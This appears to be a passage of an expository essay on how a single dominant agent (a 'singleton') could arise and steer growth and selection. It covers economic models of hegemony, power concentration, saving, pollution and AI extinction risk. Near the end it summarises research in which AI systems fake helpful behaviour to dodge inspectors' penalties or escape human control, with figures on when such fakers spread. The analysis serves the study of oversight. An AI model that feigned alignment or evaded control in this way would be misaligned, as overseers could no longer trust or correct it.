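| 64 | 80 | 1.25 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Free resources peak at a population of 25, where one more person would add exactly as much output as he or she needs. At 100, people live at subsistence and have nothing to spare for war. A society that keeps its numbers at 25, for example by requiring people to acquire property before they marry, can therefore defeat one that lets them rise to 100. A tiny, very rich society is also weak, because its total free resources are small.

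This makes precise the argument that competition between states would prevent a return to subsistence, but it does not guarantee that living standards rise with technology. If output in the example doubled to 20√z, free resources would peak at 100 people, who would again produce 2 units each. Levine and Modica regard this as a special case. If the output added by each extra person falls faster than in the example as a plot becomes crowded, better technology eventually raises output per person.

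### Dominant but under threat

A society with 25 units of free resources could spend them on anything. In one version of the model, families choose between jewellery, which they enjoy, and swords, which they do not. The society whose members shun anyone who chooses jewellery is the one that lasts. On this account, a monarchy that spends its surplus on palaces is less likely to last than one that spends it on armies.

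The same pressure affects how a society motivates workers. Resources spent on wages are not available for war, so a society that maximises free resources uses punishment instead of pay wherever it can easily detect idleness. It will even force people to work when the burden on them outweighs the value of the product. Where effort is hard to observe, as in innovative work, it may have to pay so much that it is better off leaving the work undone.

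This version of the model does not explain why officials who control the surplus would buy swords for the state when they could buy jewellery for themselves. In their 2013 paper on hegemony, Levine and Modica answered that officials need force to collect taxes. How much force they build depends on how "exclusive" the institutions are, on a scale from 0, where courts and appeals make taxes impossible to collect, to 1, where officials can take what they want at gunpoint.

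In a numerical example, the tax rate is four times the product of state power and exclusivity, and producers cut output by 1.25 percent for each percentage point of tax. If exclusivity is 0.25 or less, an army costs more than it brings in, so officials build none. At 0.5, they set a tax of 20 percent and spend 10 percent of untaxed output on state power, the most they spend at any level of exclusivity. At 1, they need less force to collect more revenue, so they raise the tax to 30 percent but spend only 7.5 percent of untaxed output on state power. They also keep more than twice as much for themselves as they do at 0.5.

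Officials would prefer an exclusivity of 1. If state power provides few public goods, society as a whole would be better off with exclusivity well below 0.5. In the long run, conflict favours 0.5, because a state with that level of exclusivity is the strongest.

Levine and Modica argue that one state dominates less often where outsiders protected by geography interfere. China, Egypt and Persia each had a single ruler for most of the periods they counted, but India and post-Roman continental Europe rarely did. They say England and Scandinavia, protected by water, kept interfering in Europe, with England regularly supporting the weaker side, and invaders from central Asia kept interfering in India. These outsiders had populations between 5 and 8 percent as large as those of the regions they disturbed, while Mongolia's population was less than half a percent of China's.

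The comparison fits the theory, but it rests on a few regions whose histories Levine and Modica knew when they chose the explanation. Population is also a poor measure of a threat, since the Mongols conquered China despite their small numbers. Levine and Modica allowed for something like this in a later version of the paper, where they predict that hegemonies most often fall to fanatic bands who maximise power and ignore ordinary incentives. Such a band only has to hold together long enough to win, even though it could not last as a society.

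In their 2022 paper, Levine and Modica add that rivalry can also protect inclusive institutions. They found that conflict can leave one extractive society dominant, or it can leave rivals that hold one another in check. The rivals may all be extractive or all be inclusive, and innovation does best when they are inclusive. Extractive societies have the advantage when two societies fight head to head. Levine and Modica attribute the survival of inclusive societies in Europe to the cannon, and the triumph of the strongest in China to the arrival of Genghis Khan. If they are right, the way one society comes to dominate may also slow the growth of knowledge after it wins.

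In these models, a hegemon under threat cannot safely use its surplus however it likes. If it spent the surplus on art or leisure, or let its population grow to the limit of subsistence, it would probably fall sooner, so we would seldom observe a hegemon that did. The weaker the threat, the more freedom it has. If the society with 25 units of free resources faced rivals who could muster only 1, it could spend 90 percent on jewellery and still be two and a half times as strong. A singleton is the limiting case, in which no threat remains and the society's preferences determine how it uses its surplus.

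### Who holds power inside a society

Levine and Modica treat a society's officials as if they acted together. In practice, officials may be rivals, and a conquering empire may be too divided to follow any plan. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) builds on a two-player model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to study how power comes to be shared or concentrated within a society.

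*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model in detail. A society contains two or more lineages, each represented by one player who lives for one period. The player inherits the predecessor's stock of power, which might be money for lobbying, political connections or weapons. Part of the stock wears away, and the player decides how much to add, with each extra unit costing more than the last. All the players then compete for a prize, such as public funds or natural resources. The chance of winning depends on the differences between their stocks of power, and even a powerless player has a small chance.

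In Papazyan's model, closely matched lineages have strong reasons to add power, since a little more could decide the contest, so they race one another and stay level. He calls this the Red Queen effect. Lineages that are far behind gain little from a small increase and give up, which he calls the discouragement effect. A society whose lineages start with similar power can therefore remain equal. If one lineage starts far ahead, the others give up and the society becomes a dictatorship. In an oligarchy, a few leading lineages keep pace with one another while the rest give up. Each starting distribution of power leads to a unique path and end point.

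Papazyan's main result is that equality becomes unstable once a society has enough lineages. Past that point, only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies are stable. He presents this as an explanation of the "iron law of oligarchy", Robert Michels's 1911 claim that a few people inevitably come to hold power in large groups.

The logistic formula, a standard way to turn differences in power into odds of winning, suggests why the number of players matters. If a player's chance of winning is p, a little more power raises it in proportion to p(1 − p). With two players whose chances are 55 and 45 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.2475 for both, so the leader has no more reason to invest in power than the other. With ten equal players, each has a 10 percent chance and an incentive of 0.09. If one of them moves up to 12 percent, that player's incentive rises to about 0.106 while the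 others' falls to about 0.088, so the leader has more reason to invest and its lead grows.

Small societies can still remain equal if everyone has reason to hold as much power as the model allows. But if the prize stays the same, the incentive to hold power when all are equal falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. At some point it is too small to make replacing lost power worthwhile. Papazyan reports that his main results also hold for societies whose resources vary with population.

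The model's prediction depends on the number of competing players, which need not be the number of inhabitants. Papazyan allows each player to represent a class, a party or an ethnic group, so a country of a hundred million people organised into two blocs might count as a society of two. The theory does not settle how to group people into players. He cites rising inequality in many large countries as support, but income inequality fell in several of them during the middle of the twentieth century while their populations grew. The model can accommodate this because it describes unchecked political competition, but that also makes it harder to test.

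The players' short lives also matter. Papazyan says the main insights hold if players look ahead somewhat, but the results change if they are very patient. He also cites a bargaining model by Jeon and Hwang in which dictatorship is unstable when people look far enough ahead. In his own model, a dictator only partly meets the definition of a singleton, because powerless players keep a small chance of winning each contest.

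### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing far larger than its rivals. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could do this. He calls his conclusions speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

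In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When all of them grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. Davidson argues that this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that automates both mental and physical labour. Output could then buy more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would accelerate. He models this with the equation above, setting b = 1. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. For one country to reach the vast majority of world output in this way, output would have to double every couple of years. He thinks mature technology might allow it to double in weeks.

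If countries did not interact, the largest would eventually outgrow all the others. But countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world alone. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The arithmetic works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because a 25 percent share cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

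No country makes everything it needs, so one that stopped trading would have to recreate whole industries, including those that make the equipment for producing advanced computer chips. Davidson regards this as a serious obstacle but not a decisive one. If a sudden break cut output to a third everywhere, a country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, or use its strong position to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead. If its output doubled every few months, the country would soon make up the loss.

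Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader has to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, and they can train their own AI systems on the output of the leader's. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign manufacturers build new machines. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block many of these sales, which would make the country poorer for a time. Copying shortens the 4.5-year lag in the earlier example, so the leader can stay ahead only if copying takes long enough.

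One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that copying a leader's technology might become much harder. If AI systems did the research, no human would hold the important secrets, and spies could not infiltrate the project. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo. The argument works better for leaked knowledge than for exported machines, which buyers can examine however secret the laboratory is. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes the same disagreement between people who expect rivals to catch up eventually and people who think a leader could entrench its position permanently. It says debates often rely on competing intuitions.

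Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending export controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in one country might also try.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would not yet be a single agent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away. The government case is more relevant to a singleton because a country already has one agency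 with authority over the whole.

A company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start from much further behind. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's machines could reproduce themselves every month, its capital would double nine times in that period, to $512 trillion. But Davidson expects about one doubling a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world. He later considered success somewhat more likely, because the company might have much more capable AI by the time the race began, but he still called it unlikely.

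Any lead in technology would shrink once the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to take something its rivals could not later copy. Davidson's main candidate is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources would keep that share after technology stopped improving. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with 60 percent of output might end up with more than 90 percent of the resources. Davidson leaves open whether such a race would have a single winner. Rivals who saw it coming might also fight. In Levine and Modica's model, the odds of a successful attack fall as the leader grows. If that is true here, rivals would have most reason to attack early.

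## How a single agent's preferences set the growth path

If a leader makes its lead permanent, its preferences decide which growth path its economy takes among those that technology and resources allow. Economists have written little about such an agent by name, but Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom, for a single superintelligent machine that dominates the planet. He starts from expected utility theory, in which an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. A superintelligent machine might bring explosive growth or destroy civilisation. It might also pursue its own goals when people would prefer an economy that stays the same size. Naudé regards all this as still science fiction, and suggests that economists could in future build growth models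 of an AI-induced collapse.

The closest formal counterpart to a singleton is the planner in growth theory. Because the planner has no rivals or disobedient subjects, the models isolate the effect of the planner's preferences.

### Saving until there is nothing more to gain

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving adds to capital, which raises future income, but it leaves less to enjoy now. Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called Bliss. A nation might reach Bliss because more capital would no longer increase its income or leisure, or because its people already enjoyed life as much as they possibly could. He gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all future time. That plan follows the rule

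saving × marginal utility = Bliss − present enjoyment

where marginal utility is the extra enjoyment from consuming one more pound.

John Maynard Keynes suggested an argument for the rule. Suppose a nation saves £300 a year. If it saves £1 less this year, it reaches every later stage 1/300 of a year late. In effect, it swaps 1/300 of a year of Bliss for 1/300 of a year at its present level of enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, the enjoyment lost in this swap equals the enjoyment from spending the extra pound.

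To illustrate the rule, Ramsey imagined a family with an income of £500 a year. On his scale, Bliss is 8, spending £200 a year gives an enjoyment of 3, and an extra pound at that level adds about 1/60. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, both sides of the equation equal 5, so it should save 60 percent of its income. Ramsey admitted that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. As the family grows richer, the shortfall from Bliss shrinks. When it reaches zero, at an income of £5,000, saving and growth stop, even without any shortage or failure.

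Growth stops in this way only if a finite income is enough for Bliss. Suppose instead that enjoyment is 8 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to enjoyment, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 0.005. Enjoyment always rises with consumption but never reaches 8, so a patient planner keeps saving forever. An upper limit on what a singleton can enjoy therefore does not guarantee that its economy will stop growing.

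A planner who gives all generations equal weight may also have no best plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives an example credited to the mathematician David Gale. A planner has a cake that neither grows nor spoils and must divide it among infinitely many generations. Because each extra crumb adds less enjoyment than the last, making an unequal division more equal always improves it. But an equal division gives everybody nothing, which is the worst plan. A singleton with a fixed stock of fuel and no time preference would face the same problem.

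### One technology, three futures

Discounting later enjoyment avoids the difficulty. Ramsey worked out this case too, although he disapproved of it. Suppose that capital earns the same return however much of it there is. The best plan then follows a simple rule:

growth of consumption = (net return − time preference) / curvature of utility

Curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If curvature is 2, a 1 percent rise in consumption makes a further unit about 2 percent less valuable.

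To see why the rule holds, suppose the net return is 5 percent and time preference is 2 percent. A planner who postpones one unit of consumption for a year gets 1.05 units, but time preference cancels 2 of the 5 percentage points gained. Postponing remains worthwhile until next year's consumption exceeds this year's by enough to make an extra unit worth 3 percent less. With a curvature of 2, that happens when consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year.

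The following table shows the rule applied to three planners who differ only in time preference. Each starts with the same capital, which produces an output of 100 a year.

| Time preference | Yearly growth of consumption | Consumption at the start | Consumption after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 70 | 314 |
| 5% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 8% | −1.5% | 130 | 29 |

The first planner saves 30 percent of output, the second consumes all of it, and the third consumes the capital as well. For about 24 years, people under the first planner consume less than people under the second. Without knowing the planner's preferences, someone who knew everything about the technology could not tell whether the economy would grow, stand still or decline.

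In the third case, the equation lets consumption fall towards zero. Ramsey supposed that consumption would fall towards bare subsistence after the nation had used up its capital and borrowed as much as it could. A singleton ruling the whole world would have nobody to borrow from.

Higher curvature slows growth or decline without changing which one occurs. The faster the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, the less willing a planner is to let one generation live much better than another. At a curvature of 10, the first planner's economy grows by 0.3 percent a year and the third's shrinks by 0.3 percent.

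Under constant returns, growth would be exactly zero only by coincidence. But if the return falls as capital accumulates, every planner whose time preference is positive and below the initial return eventually reaches a plateau. The first planner stops saving once the return has dropped from 5 to 2 percent, as the most patient household in Becker's economy does. A planner with a time preference of 4 percent stops sooner, with less capital and lower output. Ramsey thought that reaching the plateau might take centuries. An invention that raised the return would restart growth, so a permanent plateau also requires that technology stop improving or that the planner stop using the improvements.

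A real singleton would have to spend resources to keep control. If police and surveillance took a tenth of output, the return would fall from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. The first planner's growth rate would then fall to 1.25 percent a year, and the second planner's economy, which had not been growing, would shrink by 0.25 percent a year.

### Whose patience counts

Economists who agree about the technology can still disagree about the best path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes the time preference and curvature from three economists' work on climate change and puts them into the simple model with a 5 percent return. William Nordhaus's values lead to saving of 40 percent of output and growth of 2 percent a year, William Cline's to 67 percent and 3.3 percent, and Nicholas Stern's to 98 percent and 4.9 percent. All three used much more complicated models themselves, so these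 figures are not their recommendations.

With Stern's values, people at first consume 2 percent of output, compared with 60 percent under Nordhaus's. Consumption then grows more than twice as fast, but takes about 117 years to catch up with the level under Nordhaus's values. The encyclopedia entry calls the 98 percent saving rate outlandish. A planner in a model can impose that rate, but a singleton would have to persuade or force several generations to live on a small fraction of what they produced.

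Ramsey's paper called discounting "ethically indefensible", but he had taken a different view in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private discussion society at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk, while the paper was about the rate a society should use. A planner in a growth model normally uses a rate chosen for society, but a dictator might use a personal one. A ruler who expected to be overthrown, and did not care what came afterwards, would discount the future even more.

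Patience also has to be consistent over time. Ramsey's planner discounts every year at the same rate, so later planners with the same preferences have no reason to change the plan. Suppose instead a ruler discounts at 8 percent a year over the next fifty years and at 2 percent after that. With a 5 percent return and a curvature of 2, the ruler's best plan is to let consumption fall for fifty years and then let it grow. But if the ruler keeps making a new plan from the present date, each new plan delays growth for another fifty years, and consumption falls by about 1.3 percent a year forever.

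Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that the community would always have the same motives, so no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. He also assumed that no disaster would destroy the savings, and thought the possibility of wars and earthquakes was the most serious thing he had left out. A singleton could prevent wars between states, but earthquakes could still destroy its savings, and it would have to keep its own motives from changing.

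### Stopping because of pollution

A planner who wants more consumption may still stop growth if producing it does enough damage. In the model in Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), pollution first rises with income per person and later falls, as a richer society adopts stricter rules. Growth can continue only if the rules can keep getting stricter without reducing the return on capital. If technology does not improve, stricter rules reduce that return, and the planner does best to let growth end.

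Growth continues only while the return on capital exceeds the planner's rate of time preference. Suppose the planner keeps total pollution constant. Each addition to capital then requires cleaner and less productive methods throughout the economy, so output rises only with the square root of capital, and the return halves whenever capital quadruples. If the return starts at 5 percent and the planner's time preference is 2 percent, growth ends when capital is 6.25 times its original size and output is 2.5 times. With a time preference of 4 percent, growth ends when output is only 25 percent above its starting level, half of what the more patient planner reaches with the same pollution.

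Stokey found that pollution taxes, or vouchers that permit a certain amount of pollution, work better than direct regulation because they give people the right incentives to accumulate capital. A singleton could therefore set a price on pollution and leave investment to private firms, which would stop expanding when expansion was no longer profitable.

The argument is weaker if cleaner technology keeps getting cheaper. Brock and Taylor, in *The Green Solow model*, note that theories based on ever stricter rules predict ever higher costs of controlling pollution, because emissions per unit of output must fall faster than output grows. But in the data they discuss, the cost of control hardly rose and remained a small share of output for much of the period, while emissions in one series fell by almost half, to about 17 million tons in 2001. This evidence covers only a few decades and does not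 show that every kind of damage can be reduced so cheaply. Still, it gives a planner worried about pollution a reason to invest in cleaner methods before giving up growth.

### Giving up growth for safety

Some technologies might end civilisation. In his 2016 paper *Life and Growth*, Charles Jones considered a planner who divides effort between technologies that raise consumption and technologies that save lives. If the curvature of utility is above 1, the value of life eventually rises faster than consumption, because a rich person gains little from another car but would lose a great deal by dying. The planner therefore shifts effort towards safety, and the best growth rate may be much lower than the economy could achieve, in some cases zero.

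Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version, a planner uses a technology that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing extinction. When the planner stops using it, the danger ends and consumption stays where it is. Another year of use is worthwhile if the 10 percent gain in consumption outweighs the 1 percent chance of extinction, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumed that this ratio is about six today.

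How long the planner uses the technology depends heavily on the curvature of its utility function. If curvature is 1, the planner uses the technology for 40 years, during which consumption rises about 55-fold and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out. If curvature is 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk of extinction is about 4 percent.

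With a curvature of 2, utility is bounded, and people today are already close to the maximum. If a year of present life is worth 6, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. A planner offered infinite consumption at once would therefore refuse if the risk of extinction were more than one in seven. The planner may stop growth while still wanting more consumption, because the possible gain is small compared with what everyone could lose. With a curvature of 1, utility has no maximum, and a large enough gain in consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

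Jones also found that planners should accept much more risk if the technology could make people live longer. If every year were equally good, a person with 40 years left would break even by accepting a 50 percent risk of immediate death for a 50 percent chance of living 80 more years. A planner who adds up the welfare of individuals would count the benefit of longer lives, but a singleton that cared only about the survival of the species would ignore it.

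Many decision-makers would take a much larger risk than a single one, even if all of them had the same preferences. Suppose that ten countries use the dangerous technology, and that each keeps its own gains and contributes a tenth of the 1 percent yearly risk. A country that stopped alone would give up 10 percent growth to reduce the yearly risk by only 0.1 percentage points. At a curvature of 2, each country would continue for almost 27 years, and the total risk of extinction would reach 23 percent. A singleton with the same preferences would stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. The ten countries could agree to stop on the same date as the singleton, but they would have to trust one another to keep the agreement.

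### Other goals and the resources they require

A singleton might not care much about consumption. If it wanted a fixed number of people, population would stop growing, but consumption per person could still follow any of the three paths in the table. Ramsey also assumed a constant population. If it valued territory for its own sake, it would keep consumption to a minimum and invest nearly everything, so the economy would grow at close to the full 5 percent return. If it wanted security above all, it might stop growth immediately, or first build whatever it thought it needed to stay safe.

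Even an agent with modest final goals may need a lot of resources to achieve them. Naudé calls acquiring those resources an instrumental goal because it is a means to another goal, as when a consumer seeks money for what it can buy. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued that agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources. A singleton that intends to stop growth eventually may therefore continue it until it has the resources it needs.

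Suppose a singleton wants only to keep one billion people alive at today's standard of living for as long as possible. If its stock of fuel will last 10,000 years, a stock ten times as large would last 100,000. More fuel is always useful, even though neither population nor consumption per person needs to grow. If the goal were to support this population for exactly 10,000 years, the singleton could stop collecting fuel once it had enough.

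In practice, the agent could never be certain that it had enough reserves. Suppose that the chance of failure is 10 percent, and that each extra reserve of food, fuel and spare parts halves it. The first reserve reduces the chance by 5 percentage points, but the tenth reduces it by only about a hundredth of a point. An agent that wanted only to maximize its chance of success would keep adding reserves, while one that also disliked the effort, or wanted to leave wilderness untouched, would stop after a few. Reserves also help only against dangers that leave them intact, and the disasters that worried Ramsey would destroy them along with everything else.

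*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) recounts Bostrom's explanation of why a human group with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. The group might have bounded utility, follow rules that do not require it to maximise anything, or be confused, uncertain or poorly coordinated. Bostrom thought these restraints would be weaker in an AI. The paper argues in response that an AI with several objectives would have to balance them, and that the best choice overall might not be the one that helped it take control. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that every capable agent seeks power above all else, but an AI with several objectives may also need more kinds of resources than an AI with one.

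The same restraints could limit growth after a singleton had formed. A world government that wanted only a good enough plan might stop at a few centuries' reserves, while a machine that maximised its chance of success might use other planets too. Expansion can also be dangerous, since distant colonies might become rivals. A singleton that feared rivals more than shortages would have an instrumental reason to stay small.

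## How one agent could steer selection

A singleton, unlike the planner in a growth model, would govern families, firms or programs that multiply at different rates. If it left them alone, the fastest-growing would eventually hold nearly everything in its domain. To get the future it prefers, the singleton would have to influence which of them grow fastest. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that if open competition leads to disaster, the only way to avoid it is to take control of evolution, and that only a singleton could do so.

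### Progress with nobody left to enjoy it

Evolution has produced minds, and culture has since brought longer lives and greater wealth, but Bostrom thought this record gave us little reason to expect the trend to continue. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, every observer would live on one of the others and would see a history of success. A dependable trend could also change direction. He described two possible futures in which life becomes ever more complex and efficient while everything we value disappears.

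In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers as "uploads" and learn to separate a mind into modules. An upload can then rent a module for arithmetic, or even one that makes decisions about its personal life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and inventive economy that contains no conscious beings. Bostrom thought a conscious mind in silicon would matter as much as one in a brain, so he did not object to machines as such. He also allowed that a bundle of abilities much like a human mind might be the most efficient arrangement, but he saw no reason to count on it.

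In the other future, workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete. The fittest way to live is non-stop drudgery, aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argued that today's comforts may be temporary because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do. Because of this, and because children take many years to raise, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. An upload, however, could copy itself almost instantly. If the number of uploads doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, income per upload would fall about 900-fold in ten weeks.

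Art and jokes might survive as displays of ability that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom was sceptical, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors might also inspect an upload's abilities directly, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive watches. And some displays, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies where rival chiefs destroyed their wealth, have no value in themselves.

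Patience might let altruists postpone their spending until a race is over, but it offers less protection here. An upload that has replaced its capacity for enjoyment with rented modules cannot simply resume its old life. It would need to store a copy of its former self and make sure its successors eventually ran it.

### Changing what pays

Bostrom called agents that keep their consciousness and their interest in worthwhile activities "eudaemonic". Competitors could take these agents' resources and drive them to extinction. Or they might keep all they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom considered this a disaster too, because other agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives.

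One remedy would be to prevent the dangerous competitors from arising. Uploads could catch copying errors, but new kinds of agent also come from learning, growing up, enhancing a mind or combining modules. To prevent them all, a society would have to ban experimentation and reorganisation. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

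He therefore proposed changing the conditions of competition, as laws and customs already do. Banning outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done. Taxing it and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would allow it to continue where it is most useful. Some non-eudaemonic agents are not a threat. If robots without feelings increased the world's wealth tenfold and kept four fifths of it, eudaemonic agents would still have twice as much as before.

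People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them without a tax, but Bostrom doubted that they would pay enough. Powerful competitors might rob them or influence legislation, and their descendants might stop caring. Even if a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution will hardly matter and may spend the money on something else.

A single country cannot solve the problem by taxing its most efficient agents, because it will then grow more slowly than a neighbour that does not tax them. Selection then acts among countries instead of among agents. A country that foresees this may abandon the policy before it falls behind. A singleton has no competitors, so it can accept being less productive than it could be.

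Even if this argument is right, a country with secure borders could keep its way of life indefinitely while its share of the world declined. The argument implies that only a singleton can control evolution, but a singleton need not be a government. All the major powers would together form one if they reliably kept a treaty on these taxes and could prevent any challenge to it. The treaty could not control evolution if it left out a serious competitor.

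Bostrom considered whether eudaemonic agents might survive without such an agreement, even in an open war over resources. The war would probably not set one kind of agent neatly against the other. If members of an alliance could commit themselves permanently, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for a guarantee of safety. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and forming one before the war would avoid the destruction. He did not claim that the bad futures were the default, and he left open which policies people should support now. A singleton would reduce some risks, but it might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

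### A levy on the faster lineage

Bostrom gave no figures for his tax, and the following example does not come from a published model. The two lineages described earlier grow at 3 and 2 percent a year. If a singleton takes 1 percent of the faster lineage's wealth each year, both grow at 2 percent and their shares stop changing.

If the singleton gives the proceeds to the slower lineage, a smaller levy is enough. When the two lineages are equally rich, a levy of 0.5 percent makes both grow at 2.5 percent. This balance corrects itself, because if the faster lineage gets ahead, the levy raises more money for a smaller group of recipients, who then grow faster than the payers until the two are equally rich again.

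If the lineages start with equal wealth, after a thousand years the levy leaves total wealth about 74 times smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the slower lineage about 148 times richer. Over the same period, a country with this policy would become 148 times smaller than a neighbour that started at the same size and grew at 3 percent. The singleton can accept the loss because it has no such neighbour.

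Evasion brings the original problem back. Suppose the singleton returns to the full 1 percent levy and does not hand out the proceeds, and members of the faster lineage who hold 1 percent of all wealth hide it from the collectors. They still grow at 3 percent while everyone else grows at 2. What happens next depends on how much of the hidden wealth inspectors find and remove each year:

| Hidden wealth removed each year | Evaders' growth rate | What happens to their 1 percent share |
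|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Reaches half after 460 years |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | Reaches half after 920 years |
| 1% | 2% | Stays at 1 percent |
| 2% | 1% | Falls to 0.01 percent after 460 years |

Evaders therefore spread unless inspectors remove more than 1 percent of the evaders' combined wealth a year. If inspectors catch only one evader in fifty each year, they have to take more than half of what each caught evader owns.

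A singleton can tolerate a small amount of evasion, but its inspectors can never stop working if people keep discovering new ways to evade. Suppose that 0.01 percent of compliers' wealth moves into hiding every year. If inspectors remove 2 percent of hidden wealth a year, evaders end up with about 1 percent of all wealth. If inspectors remove only 1.1 percent, evaders end up with about 10 percent.

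Inspection also costs money, and evaders don't help pay for it. If inspection takes 0.2 percent of everyone else's wealth each year, the others grow at only 1.8 percent, so inspectors have to remove more than 1.2 percent of hidden wealth each year to keep evaders from spreading. The levy itself could cover the cost when the faster lineage is large. When that lineage holds a hundredth of all wealth, the levy brings in only 0.01 percent of total wealth, but the inspectors may still have to search everywhere.

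Inspectors make mistakes too, a problem Lo and Zhao studied in their model of human and AI populations, where people limit the replication of AI systems they judge to be selfish. In one example, the inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A lineage of AI systems that helps people loses 10 percent of its offspring in each generation. It can avoid this loss by behaving selfishly, but then it risks a penalty. It can avoid the penalty altogether by faking good behaviour, which loses it 15 percent of its offspring, or by escaping human control, which loses it 20 percent.

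Selfish systems spread when the penalty removes only 10 percent of offspring. Helpful systems spread at 30 percent, but fakers spread at 90 percent, because helpful systems sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake and fakers never do. Only penalties between about 12 and 56 percent favour real help. If inspectors misjudged only one system in a hundred, any penalty above about 10 percent would work. No penalty would work if faking took fewer resources than helping.

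Some people must also remain able to carry out inspections. Lo and Zhao supposed that people who keep the ability to manage without AI have fewer children in normal times but survive when the AI systems fail. If they have 30 percent fewer children and failures strike in 6 percent of human generations, selection leaves a fifth of the population with this ability. The strongest penalty that people can impose then falls to a fifth of what it would be if everyone had the ability. As AI becomes more reliable, the share of people with the ability falls further. A singleton could pay people to keep these skills, which would make control more expensive.

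The levy must also last as long as the difference in growth rates. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an AI system's offspring by 5 percent per generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If people lift the restrictions and then support helpful and selfish AI systems equally, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its former value within one human generation.

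Agents that redesign themselves would leave a singleton even less time to react. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares how fast agents adjust to a change in conditions. In its main numerical example, removing 99 percent of the resulting shortfall in growth takes about 145 generations if only selection acts, 22 if agents pass on what they learn, and about 6 if they also search for better designs. A new tax is one such change, and agents could adjust by finding a way around it.

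### When programs design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. A program may design a successor that has little in common with itself, whereas mutations in living things are mostly small, random and roughly reversible.

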